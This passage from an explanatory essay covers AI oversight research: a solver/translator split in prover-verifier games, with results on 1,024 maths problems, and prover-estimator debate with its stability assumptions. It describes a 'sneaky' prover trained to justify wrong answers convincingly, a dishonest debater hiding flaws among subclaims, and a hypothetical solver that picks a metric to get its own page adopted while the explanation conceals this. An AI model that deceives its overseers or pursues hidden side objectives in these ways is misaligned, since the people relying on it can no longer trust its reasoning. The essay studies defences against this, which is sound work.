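Kim and Lee removed most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a *solver* to get as many answers right as possible, then left it unchanged. They trained a separate *translator* to rewrite the solver's working in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the final answer. They also trained another version of the translator to write convincing explanations of wrong answers, as the sneaky prover does.

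The test used 1,024 primary-school maths problems. Both the solver and the translator started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the model in the ordinary game had no space to reason before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee suggest this as another possible cause of its low accuracy. They didn't test whether people found the explanations easier to check.

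For code, this separation would let developers penalise the length of the program without limiting the length of the explanation. Pressure to explain clearly couldn't make the solver worse, because its training would already be finished. Kim and Lee noticed that the translator's explanations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, even without a length penalty, so clarity and brevity can improve together, at least on simple maths.

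The separation doesn't remove a side objective from the solution. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if its reasons differ. In the checkout trial, a faithful translator would keep the solver's decision to count placed orders and write a clear case for it. If the solver had chosen placed orders to get its own page adopted, the translator might not mention this, or might even have no information about it. The solver in the experiment was wrong on 43% of the problems, so the translator often had to explain wrong answers. The benefit then depends on whether the verifier or the user rejects them.

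### Debating probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses arguments whose flaws neither side can locate. In this version of debate, a *prover* divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the *estimator*, states how likely each one is to be true without having to find the flaw.

The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
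2. The prover divides the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover states whether the estimator's previous probability was too high, too low or about right. It earns a reward if the new probabilities imply an error in that direction, and loses reward if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim to divide further, and the process repeats.
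5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover gives ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover chooses will probably be true, so the estimator's probability will be off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate.

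A length penalty can't account for doubt about an argument because it measures only length. The 200-line argument that every module is safe is just as long if the program has a security hole, but an estimator can lower its probabilities after learning of the break-in. In an ordinary code review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the prover respond to such doubts with reliable tests. These tests could make the justification longer, so a heavy penalty would discourage the evidence that the estimator needs.

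An honest prover can always win only under two main assumptions. The first is that it can give a correct answer to every subclaim that comes up, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. The second is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then an argument is $\rho$-stable when

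$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Reversing the majority would require a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of reversing. But if a conclusion depends on 30 subclaims all being true, $\rho$ is 30, and a 1% chance of error in each subclaim gives up to a 30% chance of overturning the conclusion.

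An honest prover may lose with a correct argument that depends on many delicate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. When stability fails, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, so the method becomes less useful but not less safe.

The guarantee may also require a lot of computation. After $d$ rounds of division, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/256 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$. A prover that answers half the questions correctly might get 1/512 plus an error $\eta$, which the estimator has to keep small. The proven upper limit on the estimator's computation grows with $1/\eta^2$, which is about 26 million if $\eta$ is a tenth of the gap between those rewards. It also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims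 in each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Since this is only an upper limit, the computation needed in practice could be much lower.

According to the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake.

In the checkout trial, the case for counting placed orders depends on the claim that the new page won't change the return rate. Nobody can know this before the trial, so the provability assumption fails. The estimator can give the claim a middling probability, and the prover has no good way to dispute it. The prover would do better to count kept orders, because that choice doesn't depend on a forecast about returns.
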